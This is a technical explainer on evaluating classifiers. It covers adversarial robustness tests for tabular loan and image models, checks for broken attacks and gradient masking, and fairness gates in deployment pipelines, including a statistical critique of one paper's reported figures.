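Perturbation budgets for images assume that a small change leaves the right answer the same. Goodfellow and colleagues based theirs on precision. A digital photograph often can't record differences below 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to them. The usual budget of 8/255 is eight times as large and depends on the looser argument that people would still see the same object. Neither argument works for loan applications. If the form records income to the nearest dollar, precision only justifies a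 budget of less than a dollar, and a good model should respond to several thousand dollars of extra debt.

Many tests of tabular data standardise the features and apply one budget to all of them. With ε = 0.1, each feature can change by a tenth of its standard deviation:

| Feature | Standard deviation | Permitted change | Can the applicant make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $4,000 | Yes, by overstating it on the form |
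| Debts | $15,000 | $1,500 | Only debts the credit bureau doesn't report |
| Dependants | 1.2 | 0.12 | No, because the number must be whole |

An attack designed for images can also produce invalid records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's decisions, to network traffic records. These records store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, but the attack produced values as high as 247,739. A version restricted to the correct format produced valid records and took little extra time.

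Constraints limit which features can change, which values each can take and how features relate to one another. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that only 13 handled all three kinds. Benchmarks have started to standardise the tests. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares attacks on 11 datasets, and TabularBench ranks neural networks under constrained attacks.

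Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, come closest to the bank's problem. They attacked models of loan default, trained on records from the lender Lending Club, and of online payment fraud. In the loan data, the monthly instalment has to match the loan's amount, interest rate and term. Using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on standardised features, they counted how many changed decisions came from valid records, averaged over three runs:

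| Attack on a neural network | Loans | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore constraints, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Repair the main constraints after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Also restrict changes to fields the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

A bank that ran an attack and then discarded the invalid records would have found about four successes and might have concluded that its model was safe. An attack that produced only valid records succeeded on 2,832 test loans, roughly one in ten.

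Restricting the attacker greatly reduced the count for online payments, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the model's reliance on fields that a fraudster can't edit. For loans the count went up. An attacker who can edit every field can also make all the changes open to one who can edit only some, so the unrestricted count of 2,071 must be too low. Some of the unrestricted attack's attempts went to records that broke other rules, and only 78% of its output was valid. This is another case in which a weak attack made a model look more robust than it was.

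The figure of 2,832 may also overstate the danger. Zeng and colleagues count the loan amount among the fields a borrower controls, but asking for less money deceives no one, and the model may be right to change its decision. They describe their budget as a stress test in standardised units, not a model of what an attack would cost.

The standard attacks may not run on the bank's model. Gradient attacks don't work on decision trees, so Zeng and colleagues tested XGBoost mainly with Square Attack. AutoAttack's targeted DLR loss uses the scores of the third- and fourth-ranked classes, which don't exist for a model that only approves or refuses.

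### Whether small-norm tests resemble real attacks

Few attackers have a reason to limit themselves to changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Someone who wants to fool a camera can cover the object, for example. Robustness to small changes also doesn't always carry over to other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while the three models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

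Defenders of these tests can reply that fog was an unfavourable example. According to Croce and colleagues, training against attacks helps on average across the full set of image corruptions, and they also cite benefits for transfer learning and for resisting unfamiliar kinds of change. A small budget also rarely changes the right answer, so an error can clearly be attributed to the model. A model that fails at 8/255 also fails against any attacker with more freedom, which makes a low score more informative than a high one.

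*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The robust models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and norm. Whether robustness is worth this loss of accuracy depends on how common attacks are. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model is 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary one on the same list, and it makes fewer errors overall if more than about 1.5% of images are attacked. The best ordinary model that Bunzel lists is 99.5% accurate, and the robust model makes fewer errors than that one if more than about 7% of images are attacked, assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds.

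A small-norm test is reasonable evidence of one kind of weakness when the inputs are photographs from an untrusted source, but for the loan model it is a poor substitute for testing what applicants can do, and the realistic test is easier. The bank claimed that overstating income by up to 5% turns at most 2% of refusals into approvals. If the model consists of decision trees, the bank can again query it once between each pair of neighbouring split values, up to 5% above the true income, recalculating any feature that depends on income, such as the ratio of debts to income. This covers every permitted change, so the upper and lower bounds are equal for the records tested.

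Suppose the bank does this for the 344 people its model refused and finds that 5 of them, or 1.5%, could have got a loan by overstating their income. The result is exact for those 344 people, but a 95% confidence interval for future refusals extends to about 3.4%. The bank would need more records to claim that the rate is at most 2%.

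## Finding out whether a robustness score is too high

The software counts a case as robust whenever an attack fails, even if the attack failed because it was broken. A bank that runs a broken attack therefore gets a high score and no warning, so it has to test the attack before relying on the score.

### How AttackBench compares attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks. The code came from six libraries, including ART and Foolbox, and from the attacks' inventors. The targets were nine image classifiers, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. All 102 ran on CIFAR-10, but only 35 on ImageNet.

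AttackBench let each attack call the network up to 2,000 times per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations. After that, it returned only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack could make no more progress. AttackBench also saved the smallest change to the image that fooled the network in each run, because some implementations return the last change they tried even if an earlier one was better.

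To compare attacks that have a fixed budget ε with attacks that look for the smallest change, AttackBench ran each fixed-budget attack at up to ten values of ε. It doubled ε after a failure and halved it after a success, then narrowed the range. All these runs shared the 2,000 calls.

The measure of quality is called optimality. For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest successful change found by any attack, which gives the lowest known curve of robust accuracy against ε. Then

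optimality = (ρ × ε₀ − A) / (ρ × ε₀ − A_best),

where ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the budget at which the lowest curve reaches zero, and A and A_best are the areas under the attack's curve and the lowest curve up to ε₀. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%, and one that finds nothing scores 0%.

In the linear example with five applicants, the smallest changes that flip the four correct decisions are 0.057, 0.171, 0.286 and 0.457. Suppose a weaker attack needs changes 1.5 times as large. The area under its curve is 0.246 instead of 0.194. Since ρ × ε₀ is 0.366, its optimality is 0.120 / 0.171, or 70%. At a budget of 0.1, this attack gives the correct robust accuracy of 60%, but at 0.2 it still gives 60% when the true figure is 40%. An optimality score therefore doesn't show how wrong a robust accuracy is at a particular budget.

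On CIFAR-10, the best attack for each norm had an average optimality between 93% and 98%, so even the best attacks missed some changes that other attacks found.

### Why one attack scored 90.9% and 26%

Under the ℓ1 norm, APGD, the main component of AutoAttack, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with its inventors' code and 26% with ART's. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which is more common in image tests, the scores were 97.5% and 77.5%.

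Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of random starting points, which is five by default in ART and one in the original code. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the 2,000 calls before the search reached small budgets. A bank that runs ART at one fixed budget, with no limit on calls, wouldn't have this problem.

Cinà and colleagues found the difference in the number of starts by inspecting the code, so it may not explain the whole gap. Their results also list the 90.9% under "APGD-ℓ1", a version of the attack designed for the ℓ1 norm, while ART's documentation cites only the original 2020 paper. The two programs may therefore have run different algorithms.

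In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues also name the choice of loss function as a common cause of such differences. On ImageNet, the inventors' code used cross-entropy and scored 36% under the ℓ2 norm, while the AdvLib library used the DLR loss and scored 96%, so the original code isn't always the best version.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) still used five random starts by default in June 2026, according to its *art.attacks.evasion* page, though users can set the number themselves. ART did fix a different error, according to the release notes on Trusted-AI's *Releases* page. Version 1.14.0 introduced a cross-entropy loss for APGD that took the predictions and labels in the wrong order, and version 1.14.1 corrected it. Anyone relying on a score from that loss in 1.14.0 should rerun the test.

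Default settings also differ between libraries. Torchattacks runs APGD for 10 steps from one starting point, while ART allows 100 steps from each of five. ART's version of AutoAttack runs PGD, two untargeted forms of APGD, DeepFool and Square Attack by default, omitting the original's targeted APGD and FAB attacks. Its default perturbation limit is 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255. If a bank reports only that it used AutoAttack, the reader can't tell which attacks and settings it ran.

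Some of the faults that Cinà and colleagues found made an attack crash, which a tester would notice, but others gave no sign. In one test on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Torchattacks' APGD called the network once per image and never computed a gradient. Its success rate was 5.2%, about the network's ordinary error rate, so a tester could have reported a robust accuracy of 95% for an undefended network. The same library's APGD was among the best attacks in a separate ℓ∞ test that processed one image at a time, which suggests that the fault lay in how it handled batches.

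The published table lists the failed run's optimality as 66%, but the formula would give about zero. Optimality scores are therefore safer to interpret alongside the attack's success rate.

### How gradient masking works

An attack with no coding errors can still fail because of how the model computes its output. Suppose the bank's developers round the linear model's risk score up to the next tenth. The model refuses anyone who scores above 0, so this changes no decisions, and every alteration that fooled the model before still does. But PGD now fails:

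1. It asks how the score would respond to a very small change in each feature.
2. The software that computes gradients treats a rounded number as constant, so it returns zero.
3. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the applicant's record doesn't change.
4. The decision stays the same, and the software counts the applicant as robust.

At a budget of 0.3, PGD started from the original records would give a robust accuracy of 80% instead of 20%. This is gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist. The tester can avoid this here by computing the gradient from the unrounded score, or by using an attack that tries larger changes and keeps those that lower the score.

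Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made the problem widely known in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They found that seven of nine recently published defences relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Two years later, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack study found that overestimates of robustness were still common.

Testers look for three main signs of masking:

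| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| PGD finds no more errors than the single-step FGSM | Many small steps with fresh gradients should search better than one large step |
| An attack without gradients beats one that uses them | Gradients give the attacker extra information, which should help |
| Robust accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the input with one from another class |

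These signs show that the attack is failing, but the cause may be a bug or bad settings instead of the model.

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, give an example of the second sign. They ran AutoAttack's four attacks in order against three ordinary robust models and one that relied on masked gradients, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the robust accuracy of one ordinary model and the masked one after each attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

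| Attacks so far | Ordinary robust model | Model with masked gradients |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 71.4% | 35.7% |
| And targeted APGD | 67.8% | 24.4% |
| And FAB | 67.8% | 24.4% |
| And Square Attack | 67.8% | 13.5% |

Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered the masked model's score by another 11 points. On the three ordinary models, FAB and Square Attack together changed the scores by at most 0.2 points. Melis and colleagues suggest that the first two attacks are enough for such models, and for the one in the table, those two attacks needed only about a fifth as many calls. But skipping Square Attack removes one of the best ways to find out whether a model is ordinary.

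AttackBench's results also show that an attack that works on one model can fail on another. Under the ℓ2 norm, AdvLib's version of FAB had an optimality of 96.9% on an undefended network and 1.2% on one with masked gradients. AdvLib's APGD scored 96.8% and 95.8% on the same two networks.

### Masking from ordinary training

A model can mask its gradients even if nobody has added a rounding or similar step. TRADES, a popular training method, penalises a model when a small change to the input alters its output, and a setting called β controls the size of the penalty. *Auto-ART*, which reviews the literature on robustness testing, cites a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues that found masking under some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate. A team that trains with TRADES therefore can't assume that PGD will give an accurate score, even if it did for an earlier TRADES model.

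Li and colleagues looked for masking with the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC). It estimates how much further the attack could raise the loss within the budget if the slope stayed the same. For the ℓ∞ norm,

FOSC = ε × ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g,

where x is the original input, x′ is the point where the attack stopped, and g is the gradient of the loss at x′. In the linear example, PGD with ten steps of 0.01 changes each feature by 0.1 although the budget is 0.2. Taking the fall in the risk score as the loss, FOSC is 0.2 × 3.5 − 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. The attack stopped at a score of 0.25, and a further fall of 0.35 would have flipped the decision.

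A large FOSC means that the attack hasn't finished or that the loss surface is too irregular for the attack to follow. A FOSC of zero doesn't prove that the attack is good, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero. The rounded risk score would pass this check, so a tester also needs an attack that doesn't use gradients.

### Defences that use randomness

Diffusion-based purification tries to remove an attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. It adds random noise, then removes it over many steps with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Early tests gave high robust accuracies. According to *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that these scores collapsed once testers corrected two mistakes, and a second team confirmed the finding with a system called DiffHammer.

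The first mistake was in the gradients. An attack has to calculate how each pixel affects the output through the whole chain of denoising steps. The earlier tests calculated this incorrectly, so their attacks changed the images in ways that did not reliably cause errors.

The second mistake was to test each altered image only once. Suppose an altered image fools the system in 20% of its random runs. A single test will usually count the image as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters only if attackers can retry, which depends on the threat model.

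The system could instead purify each image many times and take a majority vote. An adversarial image that succeeds in only 20% of runs would then almost always fail, because it would have to succeed in most of them. But Kassis and colleagues also broke versions that used majority voting. *Auto-ART* recommends testing at least 50 random runs per input. The evidence so far covers only images, and similar defences for audio and text remain untested.

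### What a fixed set of attacks misses

RobustBench excludes models with certain features, such as randomness. Its maintainers argue that these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, except where a defence comes with a proof. Testing such models properly usually requires an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence.

RobustBench describes adaptive attacks as very time-consuming and, by definition, not standardised. Its maintainers think a fixed suite can estimate robustness accurately in most cases if the ranking excludes difficult models. They still accept results from adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack warns that its own score may be too high. Excluding difficult models is reasonable for a public ranking, but a bank can't exclude the model it plans to use.

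A fixed suite can also miss errors in models that RobustBench accepts. Many attacks try to reduce the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the gradient of one of these scores is much larger than the other's, the attack mostly follows the larger one and may miss a better direction. The Margin Decomposition attack deals with this by treating the two scores separately. *Auto-ART* reports that this attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, though the count doesn't show by how much.

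Developers may also tune new defences to resist the attacks they expect. The published version of *AttackBench* (2025) therefore advises testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

Most suites test one norm and one budget at a time, which is a larger limitation. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, for which Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but under the most damaging attack the models did worse than random guessing. The worst-case result depends on which strengths the benchmark includes, because any model fails if the changes to its inputs are large enough. It still shows that a model can have good average robustness and almost no protection against one kind of attack.

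*Auto-ART* tested leading models under several norms and found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness. Its software also screens models for masking before running the slower attacks. Of the models it flagged, 92% did have masking, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed, so a bank can't assume that an unflagged model is free of masking.

### Errors in formal verifiers

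The proofs behind a certified robust accuracy often come from programs called formal verifiers, which can have bugs. According to *Auto-ART*, the SoundnessBench benchmark revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

The refused applicant in the linear example can serve as a small test of a verifier. Her decision flips once the ℓ∞ budget exceeds 0.171, so if a verifier certifies her refusal at 0.18, its proof is wrong. If it can't certify the refusal at 0.17, the reason may just be that it uses approximations, as many verifiers do, which leave some true cases unproved. This makes the verifier less useful, but its certificates can still be correct.

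For a neural network, the tester can run attacks on the cases that the verifier has certified. A single successful attack within the certified budget shows that the verifier is faulty or that the tester set it up incorrectly. If every attack fails, that is weaker evidence that the certification is correct, because the attacks may have missed the same adversarial inputs as the verifier.

### A procedure for checking the score

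The bank can check a robustness test in six steps.

1. Run the attack on models with known answers, such as the linear example and an undefended CIFAR-10 network, whose robust accuracy should fall to about 0% at 8/255. It is worth including a model with masked gradients as well, since FAB did well on an undefended network and failed on a masked one.
2. Compare two implementations. Give both the same norm, budget, loss, number of steps and number of starting points, and write these down. If the scores differ by more than random starts can explain, find out why before using either.
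3. Raise the budget until robust accuracy reaches zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack is failing.
4. Add steps and random starts until the score stops falling. If each start has a 30% chance of finding an error, one start will usually miss it, but five will find it 83% of the time. Restarts do much less good when the gradient is zero everywhere.
5. Add an attack that doesn't use gradients and, if the model has an unusual defence, one designed for that defence. If the model is random, average the gradients over many runs and test each altered input repeatedly.
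6. Combine the results case by case, as AutoAttack does. Run each successful input through the deployed model again, and check that it is within the budget and is a valid record.

The last step can change the score considerably. Suppose that, out of 100 test cases, the model gets 40 wrong under one attack and 35 wrong under another, including 20 that it gets wrong under both. The stronger attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Together the attacks cause errors in 55 cases, so the bank should report 45% and describe it as an upper bound.

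## Building the checks into training and deployment

A result from March is weak evidence about the model the bank runs in June, after it has retrained the model, moved the threshold and upgraded its software. Teams therefore build the checks into the pipeline, which repeats them for each new version and can stop a release.

### Joining the toolkits to a pipeline

In 2019 Romeo Kienzler of IBM described three ways to connect AI Fairness 360 to a pipeline. In the "data-driven" design, the toolkit computes its metrics from a database of the model's predictions and the true labels. In the "model-driven" design, the toolkit receives only the model and a description of its inputs, so it has to run the model on artificial data. Kienzler had not confirmed that this would work. The "hybrid" design runs the model on the test records during the check. This suits the bank best because it tests the decisions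 of the model awaiting release, while a database could still hold those of an earlier model.

Kienzler's prototype used the first design. It attached the fairness metrics to each data file as extra fields but had no rule for stopping a file with bad scores.

CLAIMED, a library of ready-made pipeline steps from IBM and the University Hospital of Basel, added such a rule. *CLAIMED, a visual and scalable component library for Trusted AI* (Kienzler and Nesic, 2021) demonstrates it on a neural network for detecting COVID-19 in lung scans. The pipeline, which runs on Kubeflow, downloads the scans, removes unusable files, sorts the images by diagnosis, then trains and evaluates the network. The library's evaluation steps include all three IBM toolkits. A "blessing" step then determines from the evaluation results whether the model may proceed to publishing.

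Kienzler and Nesic don't specify a metric or limit for the blessing, so each user has to supply the rule. TensorFlow Extended, Google's pipeline software, works similarly. Its Evaluator component blesses a model that meets the user's limits, overall or for chosen groups, and its Pusher component deploys only blessed models.

A team that copies the CLAIMED design today needs newer components. KFServing, which published the finished model, is now KServe, and the component that connects ART to Kubeflow has the security flaw described earlier.

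| Step | What the software does | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Data check | Compares the records with a list of rules | Yes |
| Training run | Logs settings, data version and metrics | No |
| Deployment gate | Compares metrics with limits | Yes |
| Model registry | Stores attributions with the model version | Rarely |
| Explanation service | Computes attributions on request | No |
| Monitoring | Compares live data with reference data | No, but it can raise an alarm |

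### Checking the data and logging the run

Simple data checks can miss obvious faults. The UCI Machine Learning Repository hosts heart-disease records for 303 patients from Cleveland, each labelled from 0 (no disease) to 4. *Materials and Methods* (2024), an account of one project that used these data, reports no empty cells but six records with a question mark in place of a value. A check that only counts empty cells would pass these records as complete, but a list of permitted values for each column would catch the question marks. Requiring the final label to be 0 or 1 would also catch a script that failed to merge labels 1 to 4 into a single positive label.

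For fairness, the data check should also count the people and the positive labels in each group. These counts show, before training, whether the later test can detect a gap large enough to matter. The pipeline must then keep the sensitive attribute available for that test. The scans in the CLAIMED demonstration came with each patient's sex and age, but the pipeline used only the diagnosis, which determined the folder each image went into. Anyone adding a fairness check would have to keep sex and age in a separate table.

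MLflow, a widely used open-source tracker, records each training run's settings, metrics and files, and its registry gives each released model a version number. Most teams log summary metrics such as the demographic parity difference. The bank should also log the eight counts in its two confusion matrices, so that anyone can recompute the group metrics and check whether the reported figures agree with each other.

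### Attributions without a pass mark

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for running machine-learning models in production (MLOps). Only two fairness gaps can block a release. The paper also describes SHAP and LIME as gates, but the pipeline only computes their attributions and stores them with the model version.

This is common because there is no correct value for how much an applicant's debts should contribute to her score, so a person has to look at the saved explanation. Kienzler and Nesic applied LIME to their scan classifier and saw that it relied on areas where bones lay over lung tissue, which they took as a sign of a problem with the classifier. A pipeline that only saved the LIME image could have released the classifier anyway.

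Hossain and colleagues asked ten clinicians to review explanations for three patients. The clinicians rated SHAP's global plot 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and LIME's explanations 3.1. The ratings reflect how well the formats suit clinicians, not whether the model is good, since a plot can be clear even when the model is bad.

The bank can automate the few checks that have a right answer, such as running the explanation code on the linear loan model, where the correct attributions are known. A failure should stop the release because it means the code is broken.

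### Explanations from a running service

If applicants can ask for reasons at any time, the bank needs to compute attributions on demand. KServe can run an "explainer" beside the deployed model, with one address for decisions and another for explanations. TrustyAI, an open-source project that began at Red Hat, supplies SHAP and LIME explainers for KServe.

An explainer that queries the deployed model always explains the current version, but it can require a lot of computation. With 30 features and 100 background records, KernelSHAP's default settings require 2,108 × 100 = 210,800 scores for one explanation. TreeSHAP needs far less computation, but it has to read the model's trees, so the explainer needs its own copy of the model. If the bank updates the deployed model but not the copy, its letters will explain the old model's decisions. The service can catch this by adding its attributions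 to the average background score and comparing the sum with the score that the deployed model returned.

### A gate at five percentage points

Continuous integration software runs a set of tests whenever somebody changes the code. Hossain and colleagues use it to block deployment if either the demographic parity difference or the equalized odds difference exceeds 0.05 on the validation data. The fairness audit takes 41 seconds, so running time is no obstacle.

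Their main experiment predicts heart disease from the Cleveland data. They divided the patients 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, with the same mix of sex and diagnosis in each, and reported these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, before mitigation | 88% | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| XGBoost, after mitigation | 86% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
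| Logistic regression | 82% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The mitigation was reweighting, which makes some training records count more than others. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by the share of patients with the same diagnosis who are the same sex. A woman with heart disease therefore counts about 4.6 times as much as a man with it, and both sexes have the same base rate in the weighted data. The validation patients keep their real base rates.

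Those base rates differ a great deal. davidhintelmann's *Supervised Machine Learning Project*, a notebook on GitHub, counts 201 men and 96 women with complete records, of whom 55.72% and 26.04% had heart disease. That agrees with the overall rate of 46.1% in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Hossain and colleagues filled in missing values instead of dropping records, so the six incomplete ones, which the notebook also prints, belong in the count:

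| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 206 | 97 |
| With heart disease | 114 (55%) | 25 (26%) |
| Patients in a 20% validation set | about 41 | about 20 |
| Of these, with heart disease | about 23 | about 5 |

### How often a fair model would pass

Suppose a model's true selection rate is 46% for both sexes. With 41 men and 20 women, the error formula used earlier for the loan model gives a standard error of 13.6 percentage points for the gap. The measured gap would fall within the gate's 5-point limit only about 28% of the time.

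A model with a true 10-point gap would pass about 22% of the time, so the gate hardly distinguishes it from a model with no gap. Fixing the mix of sex and diagnosis in each set removes some of the noise. For a model that is about 85% accurate, the standard error falls to around 10 points, and the chance of passing rises to just under 40% with no gap and about 24% with a 10-point gap.

The equalized odds limit is harder to meet. Only five women in the validation set have heart disease, so one changed prediction moves the women's true positive rate by 20 percentage points. A model with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 15% for both sexes would meet this limit in only about 7% of validation sets.

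Retraining after a failure makes the gate even weaker. Hossain and colleagues' pipeline starts retraining automatically when a model fails. If a team drew new validation patients for each attempt and every attempt produced a model with a 10-point gap, each model would have a 22% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of five passed would be 71%. If the team reused the same patients instead, it would gradually select a model that suits those 61 people.

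The same gate makes more sense on the paper's largest dataset, which has 70,000 patients from the data-sharing site Kaggle. A 20% validation set holds 14,000 people, so the standard error of the gap is about 1 point or less if neither sex is rare. The reported gaps on this dataset range from 1.1 to 3.4 points. At the selection rates in the Cleveland example, a model with no true gap would need about 760 validation patients of each sex to pass the 5-point limit 95% of the time.

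### Whether the reported figures can hold together

The figures for the mitigated model also conflict with each other. By the selection-rate identity, a model with equal error rates for both sexes has a selection gap equal to the difference in base rates, 0.296 here, multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An equalized odds difference of 0.03 lets both of the women's rates be 3 points higher than the men's, which narrows the selection gap by at most 0.03. For the gap to be 0.04 or less,

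0.296 × (TPR − FPR) − 0.03 ≤ 0.04,

where TPR and FPR are the men's rates. So TPR − FPR can be at most 0.24.

The most accurate model that meets these conditions is right for only 196 of 303 patients, or 65%. It detects about 27 of the 114 men with heart disease and 7 of the 25 women with it, and correctly clears all 92 healthy men and 70 of the 72 healthy women. Allowing for rounding in the reported gaps raises its accuracy to 66%, which is 20 points below the reported 86%. A model with 86% accuracy and a demographic parity difference of 0.04 would have an equalized odds difference of at least 0.17, even after allowing for rounding.

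Sampling noise can't explain the conflict, because the identity holds exactly for the counts in any set of patients, and the split keeps the base rates nearly the same in each set. The three figures therefore can't describe one model's decisions on one such set. They may come from different patients or different sets of predictions. Hossain and colleagues do not publish the counts by sex needed to resolve the conflict.

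The figures before mitigation may have come from running the metrics on the true labels instead of a model's predictions. That would give a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for both sexes. The equalized odds difference would then be 0, and the demographic parity difference would equal the difference in base rates, which is 0.31 for the validation counts above. A real model tested on so few people is unlikely to have an equalized odds difference of exactly zero, and if it did, an accuracy of 88% would limit the selection gap to about 0.23. Hossain and colleagues write that they carried out this audit before training the model. If they used the true labels, the headline fall from 0.31 to 0.04 compares the patients' diagnoses with a model's predictions.

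No accurate model could pass this gate on patients like these, because limiting both gaps to 0.05 caps accuracy at about 69%. A program that labels every patient healthy passes with both gaps at zero and is right 54% of the time.

### What a gate needs besides a limit

A fairness gate therefore needs to be paired with a minimum standard of usefulness. Hossain and colleagues measured net benefit, which is the share of true positives minus a penalty for false positives. On the Kaggle data, with patients treated if their risk was 15% or more, their models scored 0.412, while treating every patient scored 0.411. They conclude that mitigation preserved the models' usefulness, but at this threshold the models were barely more useful than treating everyone.

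The limit must also be the same everywhere. The paper's abstract says the demographic parity difference stayed at or below 0.05 in production, but a later passage reports 0.07 and calls it compliant. A gap of 0.07 meets the limit of 0.10 that the paper uses for its first audit but exceeds the gate's limit. If the gate and the monitoring software read their limits from one file, they can't apply different ones.

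For the bank, a gate based on the confidence interval would work better than one based on the measured gap. It could release the model if the whole interval lies within the 3-point tolerance, block it if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise send the result to a named person. The gate would block the present model, which has an interval of about 4 to 16 points. Many later versions would go to the named person because the bank has too few records for a firm answer. The log should show what that person decided and why.

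### The same model on different hardware

After a model passes the gate, the way the computer carries out its arithmetic can still change. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, held the trained model, the records, the threshold and the audit code constant and changed only the numerical execution, which covers the precision of the numbers, how the computer rounds them and the order in which it adds them. They audited logistic regression, small neural networks, tree models and two language models on public data about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission.

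Ordinary changes in arithmetic had little effect. TF32, a common setting on Nvidia chips, rounds numbers before multiplying them. Compared with high-precision arithmetic, it changed 41 of a language model's 204,204 decisions on one chip and 39 on another. Only about 22 decisions changed on both chips, so who was affected depended partly on the chip. None of the 312 audit verdicts changed under the tests that Zhang and Chu had specified in advance. But when they reweighted the census records to represent the population, one gap rose from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one chip and 0.0503 on the other, crossing the limit of 0.05.

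Organisations often serve large models at lower precision to save money, and this had a larger effect. Zhang and Chu asked a language model with 24 billion parameters to predict whether people were employed, and compared the results for men and women. They ran it in standard 32-bit arithmetic and then in serving software that used 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8):

| | 32-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
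| Share of people selected | 44.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.0567 | 0.0417 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.0515 | 0.0394 |
| Demographic parity difference, same number selected | 0.0567 | 0.0541 |
| Equalized odds difference, same number selected | 0.0515 | 0.0481 |

With a limit of 0.05, the 32-bit version failed on both metrics and the 8-bit version passed on both. Much of the improvement came from the 8-bit version selecting more people. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold so that both versions selected the same number, the 8-bit version failed on demographic parity.

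They caution against concluding that 8-bit arithmetic makes a model fairer. The 95% sampling intervals for the two 32-bit gaps were 0.043 to 0.070 and 0.033 to 0.070. Both contain the limit, so a different sample of people could have reversed the verdicts without any change in precision. The same was true of every pass-or-fail verdict that changed at the thresholds fixed in advance. But at another threshold, explored later, 8-bit serving reversed a verdict whose interval lay wholly above the limit. Retraining also causes more variation than ordinary arithmetic does. A new random seed changed 6 of the small neural networks' 60 verdicts.

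A practical audit tests the configuration that the bank will serve. Testing a large model at high precision also takes a lot of processor time. The 32-bit version of the 24-billion-parameter model needed 22.5 times as much as a 16-bit version. A team might reasonably serve the 16-bit version, but it then has to audit that version.

Zhang and Chu propose that the auditor list the acceptable configurations before seeing any scores, run each at least twice and report the range of every metric. If the organisation under audit made the list, it could search for a configuration that passes. A change of chip, driver, software version or precision reopens the audit, and the old result stands only if rescoring the audit records gives the same decisions and verdicts. An outside auditor can't currently verify these settings for a vendor-hosted model, so a bank that rents a language model should record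 them as unverified.

The loan model is less of a concern if it is tree-based, because changing only the arithmetic never altered a tree model's decision in the study. The bank should still run its 1,000 validation records through the live application system and compare each decision with the one on file. This also catches a wrong threshold or a difference in how the release code fills in missing incomes, either of which could change far more decisions than rounding does.

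### Monitoring before the labels arrive

Once the model is running, the bank doesn't learn whether an applicant repays until long after the application. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, points out that without true labels it is extremely hard, and often impossible, to estimate accuracy, equal opportunity or equalized odds. Monitoring software such as TrustyAI can still track selection rates by group from the live decisions, because these rates don't require labels. But a change in the gap between groups may come from the applicants as well as from the model.

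Waiting won't let the bank measure the true positive rate, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by approving a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse. Among 1,000 applicants like those in the validation data, the model refuses 344. Approving one in twenty of them would mean about 17 extra loans. Only four or five would be repaid, two or three of them by women. At a small lender, estimating the women's true positive rate this way would take years, and the borrowers who default would be harmed.

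Most monitoring therefore checks for drift, a change in the data since training. Hossain and colleagues measure drift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference between two distributions in the share of cases below any given value. If 30% of past applicants and 45% of recent ones earn under $40,000, and the difference is no bigger at any other income, the KS statistic for income is 0.15. Their pipeline retrains the model when the statistic exceeds 0.20.

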